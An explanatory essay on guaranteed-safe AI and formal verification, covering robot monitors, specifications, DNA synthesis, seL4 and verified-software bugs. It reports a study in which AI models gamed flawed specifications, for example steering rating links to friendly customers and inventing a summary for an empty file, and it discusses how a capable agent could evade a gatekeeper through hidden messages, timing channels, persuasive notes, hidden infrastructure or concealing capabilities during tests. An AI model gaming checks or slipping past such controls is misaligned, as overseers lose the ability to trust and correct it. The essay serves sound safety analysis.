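Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 2 m/s, which is safe if nobody exceeds 3 m/s, and someone runs out from behind the shelf at 6 m/s. They collide after 0.54 seconds, with the robot still moving at 0.9 m/s. A camera could measure the runner's speed within a tenth of a second, but the robot is already braking as hard as it can, so the measurement can't prevent or soften this collision. The robot can then slow to 1.2 m/s for the rest of the shift to protect the next person.

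A monitor protects against the first failure only if the system can notice the problem, switch over and complete the fallback manoeuvre before the harm occurs. Some assumptions can be checked early. A car can test the road's grip long before it needs to stop, but only by braking hard, because gentle braking at 1 m/s² feels the same on a dry road that allows 6 m/s² as on a wet one that allows 2 m/s².

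The fallback must also not depend on the assumption that has failed. If a monitor detects weak brakes, switching to a fallback that relies on full braking helps little. Engineers can avoid this by verifying the fallback against a model that covers a wider range of conditions than the main controller's model, as Trakas and colleagues do with their large initial margin.

Rare events are hard to monitor because they provide little data. If the share of runners rises from 0.1 to 2 per cent, about 50 people will pass on average before the monitor sees one. That single runner might be a coincidence, since even at the old rate there is a 5 per cent chance of at least one runner among 50 people. Near misses are more informative, since a robot that keeps ending up closer to people than predicted provides evidence before it hits anyone.

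An imperfect monitor can be worth having alongside a guarantee, despite Hatfield-Dodds's objection that it would be pointless. If a model is dangerously wrong on one mission in 100, and the monitor catches nine in ten of these cases in time, the risk from model error falls to one in 1,000.

The size of this reduction depends on how well the monitor works, which engineers can measure only for faults they know about.

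## Whether harm can be modelled and specified

A monitor or a verifier can check only for harm that somebody has defined. A collision is easy to define as a distance of zero, and a programmer can write down what a sorting program should do. But nobody has a formula for whether a DNA sequence is dangerous to people, or whether a chatbot has misled someone.

### Reaching a goal and avoiding listed states

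Robot engineers often use reach-avoid specifications, which require a system to reach a target without entering an unsafe state on the way. *VeRecycle* (2025) defines such a specification by its target states, unsafe states, initial states and a minimum probability of success. For a warehouse robot, the initial state might be its charging dock, the target a packing station, and the unsafe states those in which it moves within half a metre of a person. If the minimum probability is 0.999, the robot must have at least a 99.9 per cent chance of reaching the station without moving that close to anyone.

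*Scalable Synthesis of Time-Varying Stochastic Control Certificates via Sequential Optimization* (2026) describes reach-avoid properties as a building block for richer specifications, but notes that the exact probability of satisfying them is usually intractable for nonlinear systems with random disturbances. Engineers therefore look for a certificate that bounds this probability. A common kind gives every state a score of at least 0, with a score of at most 1 at the start and at least 1,000 in every unsafe state. Until the robot arrives or the score reaches 1,000, the score must fall on average by at least a fixed amount at each step. By Ville's inequality, the score has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000. If it never does, the robot arrives, because the score cannot keep falling forever without going below 0.

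*Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Xia and Cosner, 2026) applies the idea to a dribbled ball, which the controller can influence only at moments of contact. The safety filter cut collisions from 68 to zero in 200 episodes, and the ball still reached its goal. In a separate comparison, the certificate covered 93.6 per cent of the region that truly met the specification, so it was only slightly conservative.

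Ammann uses this form to answer critics who say that nobody can formalise human values. She argues that a guarantee needs only conservative limits on which states the system may enter in a particular setting, and that engineers can specify the task separately. This is a good reply for the warehouse, where a short list covers most of the serious harms. But the limits allow any harm the list leaves out, so a robot that keeps its distance from everyone may still park in front of a fire exit.

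An agent's goal matters as well as the limits on its actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, highlights a test of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agents to complete the task safely.

### Specifying only what the system can recover from

Engineers can specify even less if they have a fallback controller, because the verifier then has to check only that the fallback can still take over safely. For the robot, they need to specify only one kind of state that is certainly acceptable, such as standing still away from people and doors, and the harms that no fallback can reverse, such as hitting someone.

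This works best when irreversible harms are few and easy to name. A program that handles passwords cannot undo a leak by shutting down, so its specification has to rule out leaks from the start.

### Levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications, like world models, by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | The judgement of a group of people |
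| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system that nobody can inspect |
| 3 | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Logical rules in which neural networks recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | Rules assembled by AI from parts that people have audited |
| 6 | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety properties |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context |

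A requirement that a robot keep a minimum distance from a person is at level 3. A ban on harmful advice would need either a comprehensive definition of harm (level 6) or a neural network that detects harm (level 4). If it uses a network, the guarantee is only as reliable as the network's classifications.

Engineers can sometimes avoid a hard definition by specifying how the whole system should behave. Nobody can write a formula for which camera images contain a pedestrian, but a specification can still require a self-driving car to keep away from pedestrians. Learning a specification from human behaviour is less promising. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most kinds of data fit several different sets of preferences, however much data there is.

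### Turning intent into a specification

Software should be a favourable case, because a specification can describe a program's inputs and outputs exactly. Intent formalisation is the automatic translation of requests in ordinary language into specifications that a machine can check. But such a request may have several meanings. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which leaves out any number that appeared twice.

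Experts can miss errors in a specification. GPT-4 wrote one for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required the result to contain only elements that appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated the specification as strong, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification should also have required the result to include every common element.

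Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct. A system called TiCoder therefore generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which they give different outputs, and asks the user which outputs are right. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents write specifications without such help. It used 581 problems from programming contests and turned each agent's specification into a program that accepts or rejects examples. The tests included inputs that human competitors had devised to break one another's solutions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8 per cent of the problems. Other leading models managed 51.1 to 57.8 per cent,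 and open-source models at most 25.5 per cent. Agents often failed to specify problems that they could solve in code.

These errors have different consequences. Suppose a program must find the first position of 20 in the sorted list 10, 20, 20, 30. A specification that accepts any position containing 20 is too weak, so a verifier could certify a wrong program. A specification that requires the answer to always be a position in the list is too strong, because a correct program must be able to report that a number is missing. A specification may also assume that no number appears twice, in which case a proof would not cover this list. *LiveFMBench* (2026) adds the error of overlooking the frame condition, which states what a program must leave unchanged. Without that condition, a program that sorts one list correctly but erases another could still meet its specification.

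These results predate the latest models, and AI will probably get better at writing specifications, but checking them is harder to automate. A language model acting as judge missed 26 per cent of the failures that Agarwal and colleagues' tests caught. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* also finds that translations into formal language are usually well formed but often wrong in meaning, which can give false assurance. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of this step, with AI helping them to spot omissions. That is reasonable for a sorting program, because users can recognise a wrong output, but they may not recognise a dangerous molecule.

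### Three specifications for a DNA synthesiser

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesisers, which make DNA to order, should not operate without a proof of safety. They also proposed that AI systems for biochemical design should produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans".

Hatfield-Dodds objects that modelling biological harm would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect someone would require a complete simulation of the virus and the body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

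Omohundro answers that he and Tegmark meant a biosafety board, not a machine, to decide which sequences are safe. The board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and the synthesiser would make only those. The proof would show that nobody, including a hostile AI system, could make the synthesiser bypass the list.

Ammann defends a more ambitious idea, again arguing that a model can be sound without being exact. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. That requires a model of how those proteins interact with a tiny patch of the cell's surface, not of the whole body.

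These are three different specifications:

| Specification | What the proof has to model | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| The product is harmless to people | Everything it could do in a human body | Harm to animals, crops and ecosystems |
| The virus cannot enter human cells | Viral proteins and the surfaces of human cells | Toxins and other routes to harm |
| The machine makes only approved sequences | The machine and its protection against tampering | Mistakes on the list, and machines without this protection |

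The objection by Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds is convincing against a proof of harmlessness, but it does not affect the approved list, which needs no biological theory. The list is the most practical of the three because people decide which sequences are safe, so this does not have to be proved. If the board approves a dangerous sequence, the machine will make it and the guarantee will still hold. The list also blocks every new medicine until the board has reviewed it.

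Ammann's test would allow harmless new sequences without individual review, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. She would therefore allow a flagged sequence if an antibody could neutralise the threat, and acknowledges that the scheme is beyond current capabilities. Her argument shows that a biological guarantee need not require simulating a whole person, but biologists would still have to show that the test covers every way into a cell.

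The strongest version that critics discuss appears in the proposal itself. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which needs only a list of those pathogens. But they also describe an AI system that verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a limit, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. That would require much of the biology that Dickson considers out of reach.

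### Bugs in somebody else's system

A commenter on Dickson's article raises the same problem for software. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, and with more effort might prove that it always behaves exactly as intended. But the commenter asks how anyone could prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet.

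A program might send only requests that look harmless, but a particular sequence of them might still corrupt a server's data. To rule this out, the proof would need a model of every server the program might contact, including the servers' bugs. A specification could forbid all outside contact, but then the program could do nothing useful online. The commenter expects the problem to be much harder in biology, where nobody has the equivalent of the server's source code.

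Omohundro proposes verifying the infrastructure that an AI system might attack. If a server's owner proves that no sequence of requests can corrupt its data, the AI system's developer doesn't have to prove anything about that server. The proof only has to cover one system, which its owner can inspect, instead of the rest of the world. However, this protects only verified servers, and Omohundro expects a difficult transition in which older systems remain vulnerable.

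### Beliefs and conversation

Human minds are even harder, because nobody can redesign them to make them verifiable. Ammann intends Guaranteed Safe AI partly for systems that are no longer safe to talk to directly, because they may be able to model and exploit human psychology. One commenter asked her how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it.

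In the warehouse, a limit on people's speed was enough, but nobody knows a comparable limit on what a person might believe or do after reading a message. A model that allows every reaction includes people who hurt themselves in response to a train timetable, so no message passes the check. Excluding the reactions that seem implausible requires justifying each exclusion for every reader, including those who are ill, frightened or very young.

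A specification also has to define which effects on beliefs are harmful. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people. A chatbot's answer might end up in a private email or a political speech, so its developer does not know whose minds to model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring a chatbot never to give advice that it believes to be harmful. This avoids predicting the consequences but requires a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network.

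Ammann concedes that chatbots are a poor fit for her approach, but for some other tasks she suggests a way to limit an AI system's influence on people without a model of psychology. If a verifier proves that an answer is the only correct one, the system can only give that answer or decline, which leaves it almost no room to send a hidden message. This could work for a scheduling problem with a single best solution, but not for a conversation, which has no single correct reply.

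### Why proxies weaken under optimisation

When nobody can define harm directly, engineers may use a proxy, something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm. For example, a company might count complaints as a proxy for bad advice. Under Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". An adviser who has to reduce complaints can do so by giving better advice or by making it harder to complain.

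Suppose an AI agent can choose among 10,000 plans, of which 1,000 are harmful. A proxy test rejects 999 of the harmful plans and none of the harmless ones. If the agent picks at random from the 9,001 plans that pass, it has about a one in 9,000 chance of picking the harmful one. But if that plan is the most profitable, an agent that maximises profit will choose it every time. A proof that the chosen plan passes the test would be correct in both cases. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system it constrains is good at planning.

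Current AI models already exploit flaws in how their tasks are specified. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings where they could score well by doing something nobody wanted. In one, a customer-service agent could improve its ratings by sending the rating link to friendly customers more often than to angry ones. In another, an agent had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty, and an invented summary would pass the automatic check. Every leading model tested exploited the flaw at least some of the time in most settings.

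Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The trained models exploited flaws 32 to 170 per cent more often. Telling the models not to exploit the flaws reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. The researchers built the flaws in deliberately, so these rates do not measure how often models cheat in ordinary use. The comparison is still good evidence that training a model to score well can make it more likely to exploit a faulty measure.

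A safety margin helps if the proxy for harm is wrong by a limited amount, such as when a robot's sensor slightly overstates the distance to a person. But no margin on distance will stop the robot from blocking a fire exit, because it can do that without getting closer to anyone. A robot that only has to reach the packing station may never stop in front of the exit, but if it also tries to save time, it will stop there whenever that is the quickest place to wait.

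## Whether a highly capable agent stays within the assumptions

A worst-case guarantee does not weaken as the adversary gets smarter, provided the model includes every move the adversary can make. In noughts and crosses, for example, a perfect strategy never loses because it has a good answer to every sequence of replies. Even a superintelligent opponent cannot beat it, because that opponent has the same empty squares to choose from as any other player. Similarly, a warehouse robot that can stop for anyone who approaches at up to 3 m/s is as safe with a saboteur as with a careless colleague, as long as the saboteur is no faster than that.

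Testing lacks this advantage because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. In the extreme case, someone could hide a back door in an AI model, and testers who don't know its trigger would have no practical way to detect it.

A perfect strategy for tic-tac-toe doesn't protect a player against an opponent who erases a mark while the player looks away. A more capable agent is more likely to find a move that the model leaves out, and then the proof, though still correct, no longer applies.

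### An average error rate under optimisation

Suppose a gatekeeper's model of a power grid is wrong about one schedule in 10,000. The model omits the limit on an old transformer, so the gatekeeper approves schedules that would overload it. These faulty schedules look cheaper than all the others because they send cheap power through the transformer. If an AI system compares k randomly chosen schedules and proposes the cheapest, the chance that it proposes a faulty one is 1 − 0.9999ᵏ.

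| Schedules compared | Chance of proposing a faulty one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 per cent |
| 100 | 1 per cent |
| 1,000 | 9.5 per cent |
| 10,000 | 63 per cent |
| 100,000 | More than 99.99 per cent |

The model has the same error rate in every row, and only the amount of search changes. The AI system only has to be good at finding cheap schedules; it doesn't have to be hostile or know about the transformer.

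Engineers can reduce this risk by restricting the search. If the system compares k schedules, its chance of proposing a faulty one is at most k times the error rate. With an error rate of 0.01 per cent, a system that compares only 100 schedules has at most a 1 per cent chance of proposing a faulty one. Alternatively, trusted software could pick at random from the cheapest 1 per cent of all schedules. At most 1 per cent of these are faulty, because only 0.01 per cent of all schedules are. Both methods give up some savings, and the second fails if the AI system supplies the list of schedules, since it could fill the list with faulty ones.

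Redundancy has a similar weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components each fail at most once in n cases, and their failures are independent, both fail at most once in n² cases. Two independent detectors that each miss one malicious prompt in 1,000 would both miss one in a million. This protects well against accidents, but an attacker who can try several million prompts will probably find one that gets past both. If the detectors have learned from similar data, a prompt that gets past one may well get past the other, and the attacker will need fewer attempts.

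One of Omohundro's critics argued that engineers' design rules for bridges work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and exploit the cases that the rules don't cover. Omohundro agreed that present engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. He proposed searching the whole space of an adversary's possible actions and using proofs to rule out large regions at a time. This would address the worst case instead of the average case, but only if the space contains every action the adversary could take.

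Some probabilistic guarantees do hold against a clever adversary. If a lock has a random six-digit code and allows three attempts, nobody has more than a three-in-a-million chance of guessing the code. Intelligence doesn't help, because the adversary can neither predict nor influence the random choice. But an agent can affect a world model's error rate, because the agent's choices determine which cases come up.

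### How much an answer can carry

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a person playing a video game with a robot in the real world. The player sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. The robot has no such clear boundary, because it is part of the world it acts on and is made of the same kinds of parts. A proof that assumes a fixed interface treats the robot as if it had that boundary.

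Ordinary computers already have channels that their logical models omit. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly accesses certain memory cells until bits in neighbouring cells flip, even though reading one cell has no effect on another in the computer's logical model. Attackers can use these flips to extract cryptographic keys. People are also a channel, since a gatekeeper may check a grid schedule thoroughly and still let through a persuasive note to the operator.

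To prevent hidden messages, Ammann proposes letting through only answers that are provably unique. The agent can then convey only one bit, by choosing whether to answer or decline. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, she would accept an upper limit on the information in the agent's choice. Choosing among k acceptable answers can convey log₂ k bits, so 1,024 acceptable schedules leave 10 bits, and the option to decline adds almost nothing. At one schedule a day, the agent could send 3,650 bits in a year, enough for about 450 letters of text.

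The limit holds only if the agent has no other way to vary its output. If the agent can choose which of 1,024 seconds to answer in, the timing can carry another 10 bits, so the gatekeeper should release answers at fixed times. The agent's choice of proof can also carry information, because the same result usually has many proofs. A checking program can discard the proof after use, but the highest level of verifier in the Guaranteed Safe AI framework requires a proof that people can read, so the agent can write text that reaches them. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the level below sufficient for formal proofs, since people need to understand only the checking program, which may be a few hundred lines long.

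Factoring a number into primes, solving a well-made sudoku and finding the lowest possible cost of running a power grid each have a unique answer, though several schedules may achieve that lowest cost. Whether a statement follows from given axioms is a yes-or-no question, but someone who wants to learn from the proof has to accept one of many possible proofs. Computer programs, chip designs, medicines and advice almost never have a single acceptable version. A designer can impose uniqueness with a tie-break, such as taking whichever of the cheapest schedules comes first in numerical order. The system then has to prove that no other schedule is cheaper, which is usually much harder than proving that the chosen one meets demand.

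Uniqueness stops the agent from choosing among answers, but it does not remove errors in the model. If the faulty schedules look cheapest, as in the transformer example, the unique cheapest schedule is a faulty one. Even a single bit, such as whether to supply a schedule, may be dangerous. An agent that declines to supply one on the coldest evening of the year causes a blackout unless a fallback can run the grid.

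Dalrymple and colleagues propose a much narrower interface for AI systems that write proofs. Such a system would interact only with a theorem prover and would learn only mathematics and computer science, so it would know little about the outside world. This restriction is sensible, but a system that learns computer science may also learn how computers fail.

An interface can restrict only the AI systems that run behind it. A critic suggested to Omohundro that a hostile system could avoid the protected machines by building its own infrastructure in a hidden place, perhaps underground. Omohundro conceded that this problem is potentially huge. His long-term design requires every AI system to run on a single proven infrastructure.

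### Environments that respond to a policy

Under the assumption of causal order, nobody reacts to a choice before it is made. Someone who can predict the choice comes close to doing so. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. A rare, unpredictable theft might go unpunished, so an applicant who learns from random experiments could conclude that stealing is profitable. But if stealing became the applicant's normal policy, the interviewer would foresee it and hire someone else.

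In a policy-dependent environment like this one, rewards or outcomes depend on the agent's policy as well as its actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a result by Bell and colleagues about agents that learn a value for each action. These agents can settle on a policy only if its actions still look best after the environment responds to it. They may therefore never reach the best policy, which in the guard's case is consistent honesty.

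The effect on a guarantee depends on the guarantee's form. Suppose a purchasing agent has a budget of 2,000 euros for each trip and pays 1,500 on average in tests. Once suppliers learn that it accepts any price within the budget, they all quote 2,000. The estimate of average cost is now wrong, but the budget limit still holds because the gatekeeper checks every payment. In general, a control rule that is safe against every disturbance in the model is also safe against an opponent who has read the rule, because reading it does not create new disturbances. Zhong and Zhu's condition for supervising software has this form.

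A guarantee that relies on surprise can fail completely if an opponent can predict the system's actions. If a robot guard checks one of two doors at random each night, an intruder who tries one door has a 50 per cent chance of meeting it. If the intruder can predict the robot's random numbers, that chance is zero. The designer should therefore assume that opponents know the policy, and should draw the random numbers from a source they cannot predict.

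### A model inside the world it describes

A published prediction can change what it predicts. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a map of the final route of an unfinished road. The builders see the map and deliberately build the road somewhere else, so no map of the exact route can be correct. A sound overapproximation avoids this problem. If the builders must stay on land they own, a map showing only that land's boundaries is correct wherever they put the road.

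Self-reference can also mislead an agent that reasons by proof. In Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem, an agent that knows its own source code chooses between five dollars and ten. It searches for proofs about what it would get from each choice. Given enough time, it proves that it would get nothing if it took the ten, so it takes the five. Taking the five makes the statement true, because an if-then statement with a false condition is always true. Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, makes this apparently circular reasoning a valid proof.

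A gatekeeper that modelled its own decisions could make the same mistake if it blocked every action that it could prove harmful. It might prove that approving a harmless action would lead to disaster, but the statement would be true only because the gatekeeper then blocked the action. A gatekeeper avoids this problem if it approves an action only after proving that approval leads to a safe outcome. Its approval makes the condition in the proved statement true, so the outcome must be safe if the proof system is sound. This is a good reason to require a proof of safety before approving an action, rather than block only the actions that are proved harmful.

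An agent inside the world is also smaller than the world, so it cannot hold an exact model of it. Dalrymple and colleagues regard Bayesian inference over many candidate theories as, in principle, a solution to learned world models that are confidently wrong in new situations. Demski and Garrabrant describe what still holds if none of the candidates is true. A learner that initially gives a candidate a probability of 1/1,024 will still predict almost as well as that candidate, with a total log loss at most 10 bits greater. But the learner's probabilities may not match real frequencies, and its beliefs may swing back and forth forever. A risk that it puts at 0.1 per cent could be much higher. The partial hypotheses of infra-Bayesianism are meant to avoid this, although they still have to be true.

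### Agents that change the control loop

An agent can also break the assumption of lawfulness by changing the system that contains it. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, define agency as authority to change parts of a control system while it is running. They distinguish five levels, each of which includes the powers of the levels below it:

| Level | What the agent may change | Resulting control loop |
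|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Fixed |
| 2 | Its parameters and memory | Varies over time |
| 3 | Which controller or tool it uses | Switches between modes |
| 4 | How the components are connected | Changes structure |
| 5 | Its goals and the design of the controller | Keeps redesigning itself |

Reasoning, searching for information and calling tools also add delay. Control theorists know how to handle each of these effects separately, but Eslami and Yu show that together they draw on a single stability margin. In the version they simulated, this margin is

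λ = γ − Lρ − βτ − (ln ν)/T.

Here γ is the rate at which the system settles if nothing else changes, ρ is the speed of adaptation, τ is the total delay, and T is the average time between switches. L and β measure how sensitive the system is to adaptation and delay, and ν limits how much a switch can set the system back. If λ is positive, the system is guaranteed to settle. The full condition also has terms for changes to the goals and the workflow.

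The simulations used two controllers that were each stable on their own, with γ = 0.609, L = 0.8, β = 2.5 and ν = 2.2:

| Adaptation rate ρ | Delay τ | Time between switches T | Margin λ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.03 s | 4 s | 0.217 | Settled |
| 3.5 | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | −4.662 | Diverged |

With no delay or adaptation, the formula requires at least 1.3 seconds between switches, and the simulated system became unstable close to that value. Eslami and Yu treat a negative margin as a warning of instability, but their theorem shows only that a positive margin is enough for stability, so a system with a negative margin may still settle.

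A fast machine leaves little time for deliberation. In the stable case, a further delay of 0.09 seconds would use up the remaining margin, and a call to a large language model often takes longer. Designers can enforce slower switching by requiring strong evidence before each change. Suppose the agent switches one way when a score reaches 0.7 and back only when it falls to −0.7. If the score can change by at most 1 per second, switches are at least 1.4 seconds apart. When several agents control the adaptation, delays and switching, none can verify the condition alone, so they need a shared budget or a supervisor.

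Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the necessary bounds may be hard to verify for language models, and they leave out errors caused by ambiguous language. Stability also doesn't guarantee safety, since a machine can hit someone before it settles. A verified safety filter removes much of the difficulty, even if the controller rewrites itself, but the protection is lost if the agent can also rewrite the filter, delay it or change the limits it enforces.

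### What a dangerous plan would prove

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if a world is predictable enough for an AI to take over, people can model it. But a proof has to cover every route to harm, which requires more than finding the single route an attacker needs.

Suppose there are 500 ways to cause a disaster, and the defender has a 99.9 per cent chance of modelling each one correctly, independently of the others. There is still a 39 per cent chance that at least one is wrong, and the attacker needs only one. A system can also cause harm without any plan, and an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a reliable one, because a method that works 1 per cent of the time has more than a 99 per cent chance of working at least once in 500 independent attempts.

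The defender has the advantage of designing the system. If an AI system's only output is an hourly grid schedule, it can affect the grid only through that schedule, and engineers can bound the effects without knowing what it is planning. The argument is therefore plausible for a narrow interface that the designers control. It is much weaker for an agent that talks to millions of people and writes its own software, because being able to predict its effects through one path is little help in predicting its effects through all the others.

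### The limit at new physics

Ammann hopes to contain systems that may be able to manipulate people, copy themselves to other computers or do research without help, but that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A system that could do that might be able to act in ways that no model based on known physics includes.

Dalrymple and colleagues would address part of this problem by having the specification require that the system never leave the conditions in which current physics is accurate. Omohundro considers those conditions hard to escape. The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator built so far, needs a 27-kilometre ring to reach about 10¹³ electronvolts, 100 times the limit he uses. He suggests calculating how much time and energy an AI system would need to leave the range of current theory. He also thinks it possible, but unlikely,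 that powerful AI could control matter precisely enough to violate the statistical assumptions he would add as axioms.

There are probably easier ways around a guarantee than secret physics. Rowhammer relies on ordinary electrical effects in memory chips that the logical model left out. A system far below Ammann's limit could find a similar effect, so the level of capability at which a guarantee fails depends on how much its model omits.

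Someone also has to show that a system is below the limit. That requires testing what it can discover, but a system that recognises the test may hide what it knows.

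## Whether proofs reach the running machine, and at what cost

Rowhammer works because a memory chip can behave in ways that its logical model leaves out. Anyone who relies on verified software therefore needs to know how much of the running machine the proof describes. The best-documented example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls which resources each can use). Engineers have run it in aircraft and other devices for over a decade.

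### What the seL4 proofs cover and assume

The seL4 team completed the central proof in 2009. It shows that the kernel's C code does exactly what its formal specification describes. For some processors, a further proof shows that the machine code does the same as the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Security proofs show that a program running on the kernel cannot change another program's data, block its access to resources or obtain its confidential information without authorisation. Not every version of the kernel has all of these proofs.

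The developers list what users still have to trust in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main items are these, with an example of how each could fail:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on ARM processors) | A programming mistake |
| The boot code leaves the kernel in a correct starting state (about 1,200 lines) | A programming mistake |
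| The hardware works as the model predicts | Tampering, or a cosmic ray that changes the memory |
| Caches and address translation do not affect the kernel's behaviour | The processor uses an outdated copy of some data |
| No device overwrites the kernel's memory | A faulty driver tells a network card to write there |
| The engineers found every condition that the kernel's own memory access requires | They overlooked one |
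| The hardware model includes every channel that can leak a secret | Programs signal to each other through timing |

The kernel's history fits this list. In more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional error in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. In that time, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code, and in their assumptions about hardware and compilers.

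The developers know that the last assumption in the table is false. Suppose one program holds a secret bit and is not allowed to communicate with a second program. The first program can still send the bit by filling the processor's cache with its own data for a 1 or leaving the cache alone for a 0. The second program times its own memory accesses and reads slow ones as a 1. Neither program touches the other's memory, so the confidentiality proof remains valid, but it covers only the channels in its model.

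To close such channels, the kernel has to either give each program its own part of the cache or clear the cache whenever it switches programs. If it clears the cache, it must then wait until a fixed time before starting the next program, so that the length of the switch reveals nothing. Sison reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the x86 and Arm chips in earlier tests had no instruction for clearing many of the relevant components, so the kernel could not close some channels. A newer RISC-V processor has the missing instructions, and Sison's group is working on a proof that seL4 can use them to stop these leaks.

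Sison also describes a gap in what the proofs guarantee to programs running on the kernel. A programmer who reads the manual would expect that waiting for a signal leaves the rest of a program's visible state unchanged. The existing proofs do not establish this, because they show that the code matches the formal specification, not that the specification matches the manual. Sison's group has almost finished the missing proofs for some of the kernel's calls.

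### Attacks on a flying helicopter

HACMS, the DARPA programme, tested seL4 in aircraft. In 2013 professional penetration testers broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer's software on seL4 and divided it into isolated compartments. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux, which probably had vulnerabilities, but its compartment could communicate with the rest of the system only through fixed channels.

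According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the testers had six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter and failed. DARPA then let them into the camera compartment, with full administrator rights and access to all the code and documentation, but they could not break out of it. They tried again during a flight in February 2017, with people on board. Attacks from the camera software and an infected USB stick compromised some subsystems but did not affect the helicopter's safe operation.

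This is strong evidence that the isolation works, because the testers had far more help than most attackers get. But DARPA overstates the result when it describes the testers as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the compartment. The engineers had proofs about the kernel, its configuration and some of the communication code, but they used an informal argument to connect these to the security of the whole system. When they analyzed a smaller test vehicle, they also left out radio jamming and assumed that nobody could break the encryption.

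The engineers kept the work manageable by choosing a requirement that isolation alone could enforce. They had to stop the camera software from reaching the flight controls, but they didn't have to verify it. That software could still send false data, so another component had to check what it sent. As with the Mars lander, the proofs covered none of the mechanical parts.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

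The seL4 team studied its own kernel, but Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined other people's work. They chose three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which keeps copies of data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code between the verified program and the network or disk | 11 | Verdi assumed that each request would arrive in one piece, and a partial one could crash the server |
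| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to ignore duplicate requests |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the program had passed |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to program correctly. They also found many protocol bugs in mature systems without proofs. The result therefore supports verification, although three systems are a small sample.

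The other bugs were still serious. Nine of the 11 in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. In Verdi, a client could hide a second command inside a request and make the server return wrong values. Another crash came from code generated from the verified program. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server ran out of stack memory while listing the missing entries. The proof did not cover the program's memory use.

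IronFleet's server ignored duplicate requests, as users would expect, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove this feature, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known the specification omitted this feature and did not consider it part of the property they meant to prove. A correct proof may therefore guarantee less than users expect if they and the specification's author disagree about what the specification covers.

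An AI-written program from 2026 has a similar record. Ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte returns the original. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, another AI agent attacked the program with more than 105 million test runs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in the runtime, the software that every program in the same language needs in order to run. It also found that a 156-byte file could crash the part of the program that reads archives, about which the first agents had proved nothing.

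### False proofs and false assumptions

None of these failures in running programs required a false proof, meaning one whose conclusion does not follow from its assumptions. Verdi's proof was correct but relied on a false assumption about the network. A false proof is dangerous only if the checker accepts it. IronFleet's build tool had a related fault, since it could accept a program with no valid proof.

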